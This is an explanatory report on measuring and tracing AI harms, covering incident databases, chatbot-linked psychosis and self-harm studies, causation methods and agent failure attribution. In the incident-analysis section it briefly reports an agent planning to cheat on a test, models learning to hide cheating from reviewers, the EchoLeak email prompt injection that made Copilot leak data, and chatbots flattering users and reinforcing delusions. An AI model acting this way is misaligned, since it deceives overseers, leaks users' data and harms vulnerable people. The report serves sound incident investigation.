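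Cornelißen points out that when a question was answered publicly, people with the same problem two years later could find the answer, along with objections to it and perhaps a warning that it no longer worked. Someone who asks an AI assistant gets an answer that nobody else sees. If a thousand programmers ask about the same fault in private, none of them can tell that it is widespread. The company that runs the assistant could find the pattern in its records, but outsiders could not. Stack Overflow is now testing a site where AI agents share and verify solutions, which might restore some of this shared knowledge.

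### Is the same thing happening elsewhere?

Acemoglu and colleagues see a similar pattern on Wikipedia. They cite a 2025 study, which two of them co-wrote, that found people read and contributed less on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. If people were losing interest in Wikipedia generally, we would expect other topics to decline just as much.

Reddit fits this pattern less well. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities where people ask for information with other communities, and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4% in the months after ChatGPT's release, when Stack Overflow was losing about a quarter of its activity. Another study it cites found an 8.3% fall in Reddit communities that give advice. These figures are from when ChatGPT was new and much less capable than later systems, so they don't show whether people still ask as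 many questions on Reddit.

A decline in public contributions also does not prove that people know less. ITmedia reports that about half of respondents to the 2026 developer survey had learned a new programming language or coding skill that year. They cited technical documentation (59%) and AI tools (53%) more often than Stack Overflow (34%). The figures from Stack Overflow and Wikipedia support the part of the model in which AI reduces contributions, but nobody has shown that general knowledge has shrunk as a result.

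### Cognitive debt

Software developers call losing touch with work that AI does for them "cognitive debt", but they use the term in different ways. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Kosmyna and colleagues use it to mean a decline in one person's thinking, while Storey uses it to mean a team's loss of a shared understanding of its software. A team can lose that shared understanding even if all its members are still excellent programmers.

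*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviewed 76 sources in which practitioners described a growing gap between what their software did and what its developers understood. Some also reported losing shared team knowledge. Nobody measured these losses, and people who have problems may be more likely to write about their experience. The reviewers call for ways to measure what a team understands.

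Shuchen Meng turned the idea into an economic model in *Cognitive Debt*, a 2026 paper that is separate from the review of the same name. In the model, the debt is work that people have produced with AI but could not reproduce, check or correct by themselves. The debt does no visible harm while the AI works well. When the AI fails, or someone demands an explanation, people have to do the checking they skipped, and by then they may have lost the skill to do it.

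In this model, people judge the risk of a crisis by how often they have seen one. Each quiet period makes them less worried, so they hand more work to AI. If they first expect a 30% chance of a crisis each year and lower that estimate by a tenth after every quiet year, they will expect only about a 10% chance after ten years. Meanwhile, the true risk rises because their debt grows and their skills fade. The risk is higher still when a few companies dominate the AI market, since one fault can affect many users at once.

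If competitors are still producing quickly after a crisis, people may not have time to relearn old skills and do the work themselves. They may instead use more AI to repair the AI's mistakes, as in Christiano's scenario.

Much of this conclusion follows from the assumptions. The debt grows with interest and faster than skills fade, so a long quiet period almost has to end badly unless people keep practising. In the model, AI's quality also falls as people rely on it more, whereas real AI systems have improved rapidly while their use has grown. Meng acknowledges that people who understood how the debt builds up would not necessarily become less worried in quiet times. The paper illustrates the argument with simulations and does not test it against data.

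The harm has a different cause in each model. In the one by Acemoglu and colleagues, people know exactly how good their AI is, but general knowledge still declines because nobody is rewarded for adding to it. In Meng's, people misjudge the danger. The accounting firm that forgot how to calculate depreciation fits Meng's model better, because its managers saw no danger.

The models also imply different warning signs. Counting public contributions could reveal the first problem, as it has on Stack Overflow, but could easily miss the second, because people with cognitive debt keep producing good work. Meng recommends regularly testing how well people perform without AI, which could expose the debt before a crisis does.

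People in this model recognise every crisis. Real people who failed to connect a slow harm with AI would count the years it lasted as years without a crisis, and become more confident in the system causing it.

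## How much AI harm does present monitoring catch?

Nobody keeps a complete record of the harm AI does. Two of the best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both draw mainly on news reports. They are much more useful for finding out what kinds of things go wrong than how often.

### From a news story to a database

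The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom send in articles they come across in their ordinary reading. Human editors then decide whether each submission describes a harm or near miss in which AI allegedly played a part. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents.

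The OECD's monitor collects cases automatically. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and everything else. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some are duplicates, because the software processes news in four-day windows and may count a later article about the same event as a new one.

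Other entries are not single events. In February 2026 the monitor logged news of a Danish study of psychiatric patients as one case, titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (OECD, 2026). According to the entry, chatbot use had "directly led to" suicides and worse mental health, a much stronger claim than the study could support.

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions an AI harm must meet to enter a database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise that AI was involved, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining harms met each successive condition, only 1.6% would end up in the database (0.5⁶).

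Some harms are far more likely to be recorded than others. If a shocking reply from an American chatbot goes viral, it will probably be recorded as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring program that penalises applicants from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the program without anyone having identified the pattern.

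These databases are a poor test of whether dependence on AI hides harm, because they record a harm only if somebody recognises AI's part in it. If people became worse at recognising this, the databases would record fewer incidents and AI would appear to be getting safer.

### Why a count is not a risk

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms that get recorded

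If AI use triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report a harm, then the number of reported harms triples (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though AI has become safer to use. The number could also fall while AI became more dangerous, if journalists lost interest in the subject.

Databases and newspapers can also draw on each other's reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post on the AI Incident Database's website that called fraud with deepfakes (fake recordings or images made with AI) a default business model. Four days later, a *Guardian* headline cited a "study" as finding that deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

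### A test on California's roads

Self-driving cars are a rare case where we can compare press-based counts with better data. Companies that test them on public roads in California must report every collision within ten days and also report how many miles the cars drive themselves each year.

Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. (They count this as 85 months, but the dates span 74.) The database never listed more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions.

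The two series hardly moved together, with a correlation of 0.123. Slow reporting does not explain this. Assuming that the press was two months late gave the best match, but the correlation was still only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into six phases, from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

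κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month.

The database may still have caught most of the serious crashes, since newspapers have little reason to report a scraped bumper. The two sources also differ somewhat in coverage, because the database includes Teslas supervised by a human and a few incidents outside California. But anyone who used the database's monthly counts to judge how often self-driving cars crash would have learned almost nothing.

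Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous cars, accounts for the incidents. But the evidence for a real fall is weak, because random variation alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The incidents in this calculation also appear to come from the database, so if journalists had begun covering fewer of the minor crashes, the cars would seem to have become safer.

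Abraham and colleagues think that experts could get more from the database by reading the articles than by counting them. From the articles alone, they picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023, all of which changed how much the cars were driving. But they already had the California figures when they did this. A better test would be to ask experts for their judgement before they see the figures.

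Self-driving cars are also easy to monitor because a few companies with permits operate them, a crash has a time and place, and somebody records the miles driven. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues had to estimate the use of deepfake software from its popularity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Popularity there is a poor guide to how many people are using the software for fraud.

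### When almost everybody is exposed

With slow, diffuse harms, there may be no unexposed people left for comparison. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure comes from AI that other people and institutions use. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot may still wait longer in an emergency department because software ranked their case as less urgent.

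Investigators of thalidomide could compare West Germany, where the drug was on sale, with East Germany, where it was not. By contrast, few places are left where AI has no influence on medical care, news or credit, so people who do not use AI are exposed to it too. If AI harmed users and non-users equally, a comparison between them would find no harm.

The exposure also differs between users and changes over time. A chatbot adapts its replies to each user, so two people who both report using the same one every day may have had quite different experiences. A company can alter the chatbot for millions of people with one update, so a study that takes five years may describe a product that no longer exists.

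AI companies hold the best records of who uses their products and how. Even with access to those records, researchers would learn only about users. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. Surveys also reach non-users, but users and non-users differ in other ways, including education. In a US survey of 1,163 adults, 73% of those without a high-school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. Education is also linked to health, so simply comparing the health of users and non-users would confuse the effects of AI with those of education.

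Parikh and colleagues suggest using sudden changes as natural experiments. If a company tightened a chatbot's safety filters in one country but not in another, researchers could compare later outcomes in the two countries. This could work even if everyone was already exposed, as long as the company disclosed the change and its date.

### How many people would a study need?

Even a perfect comparison group has to be very large if the harm is rare and the increase small. Suppose that an illness normally affects 10 people in 100,000 each year, and that exposure to AI raises this to 12. For rare events, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

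n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates without and with exposure. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. With *p₁* = 0.0001 and *p₂* = 0.00012, each group needs about 4.3 million people.

If a quarter of the "unexposed" group is actually exposed, that group's rate rises to 10.5 and the gap between the groups shrinks from 2 to 1.5. The number of people needed almost doubles, because the formula squares the gap.

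| Share of the "unexposed" who are in fact exposed | Cases per 100,000 in that group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.3 million |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 7.8 million |
| Half | 11 | 18 million |
| Three quarters | 11.5 | 74 million |

Even the first of these studies, if it lasted one year, would need more people than Denmark's population of about six million. Following people for five years would cut the number needed to about 860,000 per group, but only if the risk stayed the same while the AI changed. If AI doubled the rate from 10 to 20, a one-year study would need about 235,000 people per group.

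An increase from 10 to 12 would still matter. In a country of 100 million people it would mean 2,000 extra cases a year.

### Who noticed the trouble with chatbots?

The effect of chatbots on mental health is the most closely studied diffuse harm from AI. Much of the concern is about psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, often by developing delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence). Newspapers call this "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it.

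In August 2023, Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted that chatbots would reinforce delusions because they tend to agree with their users, Futurism recounts. Users and especially their relatives then began writing to him about such cases, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

In London, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and a colleague had seen patients whose chatbots confirmed their delusions, but they did not know whether this was common. Morrin says press reports began in April 2025, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first story, in *Rolling Stone*, to May. When Morrin started to review the evidence, no doctor had published a clinical report of such a case. *You're Not Crazy*, which describes a patient with new psychosis, was one of the first.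 In October 2025, psychiatrists writing in *Psychiatric Times* still knew of no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots.

Relatives and journalists raised the alarm well before any monitoring system did. Morrin, whose review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* drew on 20 press reports, is grateful to the press for moving faster than scientists. But relying on press reports also made the early evidence less independent than it may appear.

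OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had far more information than any of these people. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "closely tracking" mental health and personal use for about a year. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI classified about 1.9% of chats as emotional in figures published that September. In October the company published estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a state of extreme energy and elation.

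ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so these percentages would mean roughly 1.3 million and 600,000 people a week. But these figures count people in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many may have been suicidal before they used it, and some may have found it helpful. Researchers would need to know how common the same signs are among similar people who don't use chatbots to judge whether the figures are alarming.

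### What is in the hospital records?

In 2026 two research groups published systematic searches of medical records. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen and colleagues, including Østergaard, searched Danish psychiatric records. The search covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than 10 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025, according to Gazeta.Ru's *Назван способ самолечения, ухудшающий симптомы психических расстройств* (2026). PsyPost reports that the search terms included misspellings such as "ChatGBT".

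The search found mentions of chatbots in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. Delusions had got worse in 11 of them. Six had stronger suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to harm themselves, and five had worse eating disorders, for example because they used a chatbot to count calories obsessively. Another 32 patients had used chatbots for information about their condition or for informal support.

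Thirty-eight patients in 54,000 is about 1 in 1,400. The true number could be much higher, because a case appeared only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and the doctor wrote it down. It could also be lower, because the researchers had to judge from brief notes whether the chatbot made any difference. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that entries describing harm became more frequent over time, but more patients were using chatbots and more doctors had heard that chatbots might be dangerous.

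The American study came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson and colleagues, 2026) looked for patients whose psychosis had worsened in connection with chatbot use. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the study found 28 such patients among 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, or 0.013%.

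Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, so some people develop these delusions without a chatbot's help. Counting every delusion that mentioned ChatGPT would have doubled the apparent number of cases.

In 18 of the 28 cases linked to chatbot use (64%), the chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms that the patient already had. In another six (21%), it was the object of the delusion. That leaves at most four patients in whom a chatbot might have triggered new symptoms. Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use. Bergson and colleagues take this as a sign that people in the early stages are especially vulnerable. But doctors may also ask more questions about a first episode, or people who have just become ill may turn to a chatbot for an explanation.

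Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. The timing alone is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because most cases would have come after its release even if the risk to each user had never changed. The later period was longer, and ChatGPT had about six times as many weekly users in December 2025 as in January 2024.

Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is the share of psychiatric patients with a recorded case over more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of all users with possible signs in a single week. Bergson and colleagues also write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but the denominators differ, so we can learn very little from their closeness.

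Other psychiatrists have seen few such patients. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that John Torous, who runs a digital psychiatry division in Boston, did not see the wave of them he expected after reading the news. That fits the Vanderbilt figures, since at a rate of 1 in 7,700, a psychiatrist with 500 patients would have about a 6% chance of having treated at least one. His experience is also consistent with the problem being smaller than the headlines suggested.

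### Cause or symptom?

Good evidence shows that chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions. Psychiatric News reports that Elaine Shen and colleagues tested several versions of ChatGPT with prompts that a person with psychosis might write. Every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable. Newer models may do better. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion.

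It is much less clear whether chatbots make psychosis more common or more severe. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, call this a "chicken and egg" problem in the university's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use might bring on psychosis, but someone who is becoming psychotic might also stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night. A third factor, such as drugs or loneliness, could lead to both.

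*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose illness has several plausible explanations. His doctors attributed his mania to drugs, but excerpts from his chats suggest that the chatbot also supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The drugs could explain why he became ill, and the chatbot could have made him harder to treat. Counting cases like his does not show how much a chatbot contributed to any one of them.

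Self-reports have the same difficulty. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts of harm from people who chose to answer a survey. Delusions featured in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. About a third of the 185 accounts mentioned earlier mental illness. Such accounts help researchers learn what happens in these conversations, but the survey cannot measure how common such harm is because unharmed people had no reason to take part.

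UCSF and Stanford researchers hope to learn more from patients' chat logs. If the logs showed that delusions usually appeared before heavy chatbot use began, heavy use would be a less likely cause. The researchers still could not tell from the logs what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot.

### Depression in the wider population

Surveys can reach people who never see a psychiatrist. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 20,847 people from April and May 2025. About 10% used generative AI every day, and their odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher, according to Malay Mail (2026).

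Parikh and colleagues write that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health. This survey comes close, though it recruited people online rather than by random sampling. Its main weakness is that it measured AI use and depression at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared people's conversations with their answers to a depression questionnaire. People with more symptoms sought support in 19.8% of their conversations about health, compared with 12.5% for the others. We would expect this difference if depression leads people to seek help from chatbots, although chatbots could still make some of them worse. In a sample of conversations on other subjects, ChatGPT was no more flattering to people with depression than to anyone else.

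### Counting dangerous replies about self-harm

Databases mostly miss cases in which chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when people seek support for them. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how the frequency of these cases in the United States changed from 2024 to 2025.

The databases were little help. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but only six of the 12 were about individual people. The others were safety tests and general stories, including one about OpenAI's figures. A language model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all of them from two of the general stories. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

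A survey suggests that this monitoring misses many cases. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% of the 3,466 American adolescents surveyed, or about 500, said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Nobody checked their conversations, and some may have counted a clumsy reply as encouragement. But even if nine in ten were mistaken, about 50 cases would remain, many more than either database held for the whole country.

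Mengesha and colleagues therefore built an estimate from other sources. They first estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, the share OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that about 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

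| Estimates for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, each conversation became safer while the total number of bad replies rose by about two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues label this combination "Mitigating". When they allowed for error by a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the label still applied in 58.6% of simulations. In 31.6% the trend was too unclear to classify, and in 9.8% the harm per conversation was rising.

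The result depends on OpenAI more than those percentages suggest. The estimate assumes that the same share of users was in distress in both years, so exposure grew only because the number of users did. The fall in bad replies comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the estimate of 4 million is probably too high for ordinary ones. Such errors affect the trend less if they were similar in both years. But the trend could be wrong if other companies' chatbots did not improve as OpenAI's did. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

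A bad reply also doesn't always injure someone. Most people who receive one may ignore it, while one person may die. Others may be alive because a chatbot helped them. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research in which a small share of users said that an AI companion had prevented a suicide attempt, an outcome that no incident database would record. The paper calls for studies that follow young people and repeatedly measure their chatbot use, suicidal thoughts and treatment. Such studies could show whether suicide risk rises or falls after a young person starts confiding in a chatbot, and whether they put off seeing a doctor.

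## How is a failure traced to its cause when AI took part?

To find out why a particular patient or customer was harmed, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened and work out which events made a difference. Courts and engineers usually start with the "but for" test, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. For example, a puddle is a cause of a shopper's fall if the shopper would have stayed upright without it.

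The test can go wrong when a backup would have caused the same harm. Imagine a hospital with two triage tools, which rate how urgently emergency patients need a doctor. The first wrongly rates a man with blood poisoning as not urgent, a nurse approves the rating, and he gets much worse while he waits. The second tool reviews only patients whom the first has rated urgent. If the first tool had rated him urgent, the second would have downgraded him, because it has the same flaw.

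Even if the first tool had been right, the second would have made the same error and the man would still have waited. By the but-for test, the first tool's mistake did not cause the delay. The second tool's blind spot did not cause it either, because fixing that alone would not have prevented the delay. Only the nurse's approval passes the test, since a doctor would have seen the man at once if the nurse had overruled the rating. An investigator who used no other test would name the nurse as the only cause and might leave both tools in service.

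### Holding the backup still

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known definition of what caused a particular event, which philosophers call "actual causation". Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, use a version that Halpern later modified. An investigator first writes the case as equations. The triage case needs five variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

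- *A*: the first tool rates the man not urgent
- *V*: the second tool has the blind spot
- *B*: the second tool downgrades him
- *N*: the nurse approves the final rating
- *W*: he waits

B = V × (1 − A)

W = N × max(A, B)

In the actual case *A*, *V*, *N* and *W* were all 1. *B* was 0, because the second tool never reviewed him.

The definition has three conditions. First, the suspected cause and the harm must both have happened. Second, changing the suspected cause must prevent the harm, though the investigator may keep other facts as they actually were when making the change. This allowance separates the definition from the but-for test. Third, the cause must include no unnecessary parts.

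| What the investigator changes | What stays as it was | Does the man wait? |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse rejects the rating | Nothing | No |
| The first tool rates him urgent | Nothing | Yes, because the second tool downgrades him |
| The first tool rates him urgent | The second tool does not downgrade him | No |
| The second tool has no blind spot | Anything | Yes |

In the third row, the first tool's mistake counts as a cause, alongside the nurse's approval, but the second tool's blind spot still does not. That seems right for this patient, although the hospital should repair both tools, since the second would cause the next delay once the first was working.

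The answer depends on the hospital's rules as well as on what the tools did. Suppose instead that both tools rate every patient and both wrongly give this one a low rating. If one low rating is enough to make him wait, neither mistake passes the but-for test, and the definition counts the two together as a single cause. If he waits only when both ratings are low, each mistake is a cause by itself. An investigator who has the two ratings but does not know the rule cannot tell which case occurred.

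Woydt and colleagues also use a responsibility score. They add the number of facts in the cause to the number of facts the investigator had to hold fixed, then divide one by the total. The nurse scores 1 and the first tool scores ½. The score doesn't measure blame, because a nurse with ten seconds for each patient would score the same as one with ten minutes.

Woydt and colleagues' method finds every actual cause in a case. It starts from the outcome that did not happen (here, prompt treatment) and works backwards to the combinations of facts that would have produced it. Earlier exact methods found only one cause at a time. But the new method needs a complete and correct set of equations, and it ran out of memory at 16 variables on a computer with 32 gigabytes. Investigators seldom have these equations. They need records to work out what the equations should be, and this takes up most of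 their work.

### What an investigator needs to know

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that would help explain an incident involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, often by using other software. They divide possible causes into three groups. System factors, such as training data, come from how the developers built the agent. Contextual factors, such as a misleading web page, come from the particular task. Cognitive errors, such as overlooking a line in a file, are faults in how the agent handled the task. They use the term "cognitive" without assuming that the agent thinks as people do.

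| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts, and any emails or web pages the agent read | Whether the request was unclear, or somebody had planted malicious instructions |
| Reasoning text, replies and actions | Where the agent went wrong, and what it did next |
| Model version, the developer's standing instructions and a log of changes | Whether an update introduced the fault, and whether other incidents involved the same version |
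| Settings, such as the random seed | How to run the same case again |
| Tool versions, states and error messages | Whether a tool was broken, out of date or unavailable |
| Permissions and accounts | Whether the agent had access to more than the task required |

A log of changes to an AI system can quickly show the cause of some failures. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its maker, xAI, attributed this to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. An investigator who had only the conversations might have spent weeks examining the training data instead.

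The reasoning text that many models write out before they answer is useful but less reliable evidence. One OpenAI agent, for example, wrote out a plan to cheat on a test by skipping part of it. But such text does not always match how a model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite a finding that models penalized in training for writing about cheating can learn to hide it, so a developer who uses such penalties may make the text less reliable as evidence.

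Public reports of an AI failure can leave its cause unclear, as with EchoLeak, a security flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public notices describe what happened, but not whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests or distinguished them and followed them anyway. Those two faults would probably need different repairs, and without the logs, nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the company fixed the right one.

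Logs also have to still exist when somebody asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Short retention protects privacy and is long enough for a sudden incident that people report at once. If a harm took eight months to appear, as thalidomide's did, most of the evidence would be gone by then.

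These records describe the AI, but in the triage case an investigator would also need to know what the nurse saw on the screen, how many patients were waiting, and whether nurses could easily overrule the software. Public incident databases contain little information of either kind. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the software misread a stop sign. A database could easily record both as the same type of collision with the same technical cause.

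In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present 487 records on AI agents, noting how each failure happened and marking what is unknown. Many of the entries are demonstrations by security researchers, and only 81 of the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent acted involved actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as at an early stage.

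### Can software find the step that went wrong?

Even complete logs take people a long time to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for a failure's cause, mostly for teams of AI agents that pass work to one another. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a typical failure. One agent fetched a table of the highest-earning films. Four steps later, at step 16, a second agent compared two rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. At step 19, three steps after that mistake, the team answered that five films appeared in both rankings, when the right number was six.

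*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test of the ability to trace a failure to its cause. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems. The goal is to name the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition combines a but-for test with a rule for choosing the earliest mistake when several qualify.

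Three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking the decisive errors. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and sometimes had to discuss a case before they agreed. The best automated method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

Results have since improved considerably. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to find the mistaken step. The best score was 52.4% on short logs and 39.3% on long ones, though the latter is only 11 of 28 cases. Deng and colleagues instead had a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace the failure back through the map. Across all 184 cases, this method found the right step in 52.7% and the right agent in 72.3%. It came within three steps of the mistake in 71.7%, which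 could save a human investigator a lot of reading.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer test. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the test's makers took successful runs, planted an error at one step, and kept only the runs that then failed. The true cause of each failure is therefore known, whereas the original test relies on expert opinion. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

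*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on both planted and natural errors. The method learns from past failures which words tend to appear in a faulty step. It found 90.9% of the planted errors but only 27.1% of the natural ones. Part of this gap comes from other differences between the two sets. The method had 6,257 planted failures to learn from and only 218 natural ones. The natural runs were also longer, with about 27 steps each instead of six, so there were more steps it could wrongly pick.

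Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give more direct evidence that planting errors leaves traces. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple program that read each step separately found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps. It could not have noticed that a step contradicted an earlier one, so it must have picked up clues in the wording. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on this data scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning. Models without such training lost at most 9 points.

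The trained models had learned how the test was made. An investigator who relied on one would get confident answers about real failures, and many of those answers would be wrong. The 52.7% score on natural failures is therefore a better measure of what these methods can do than the 90.9% score on planted ones.

Zheng and colleagues tested small models on short logs. When asked, one model identified the step that caused the failure in at most 14.3% of the logs, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified it in 47.6%. They conclude that the model "knows but won't say". However, they trained only the classifier, not the model, on logs with the answers marked, so the classifier may have learned clues like those that misled Xu and Gao's models.

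Investigators can also correct an AI agent's suspect step and run the rest again, which is impossible with a patient. One success would prove little, because agents often give different results on the same task. An agent that normally solves a task 30% of the time may succeed on the second attempt by chance. Eighteen successes in 20 corrected runs, compared with six in 20 uncorrected ones, would be strong evidence that the step caused the failure.

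All of this takes a lot of computation when logs are long. On logs averaging 156 steps, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) cut the amount of text a model had to process by at least two thirds compared with the most accurate earlier methods, while finding slightly more of the errors. But all these methods choose a step from the log, so they can't identify a cause that isn't a step, such as a hospital rule, a badly chosen permission or a shortage of nurses.

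### The Post Office and Horizon

In the British Post Office scandal, someone held the relevant records throughout, but the people accused could not get them. The state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI. Self-employed sub-postmasters managed most of the branches, and the Post Office made them pay for shortfalls.

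A shortfall meant a branch held less cash than the Post Office's Horizon software had calculated. Either money had gone missing or the figures were wrong, and counting the cash could not show which. The Post Office usually assumed that money had gone missing. Over about 15 years, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so it was investigating shortfalls reported by software it depended on. Its own investigator found no evidence of theft by Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch, but the Post Office still charged her with theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid prison.

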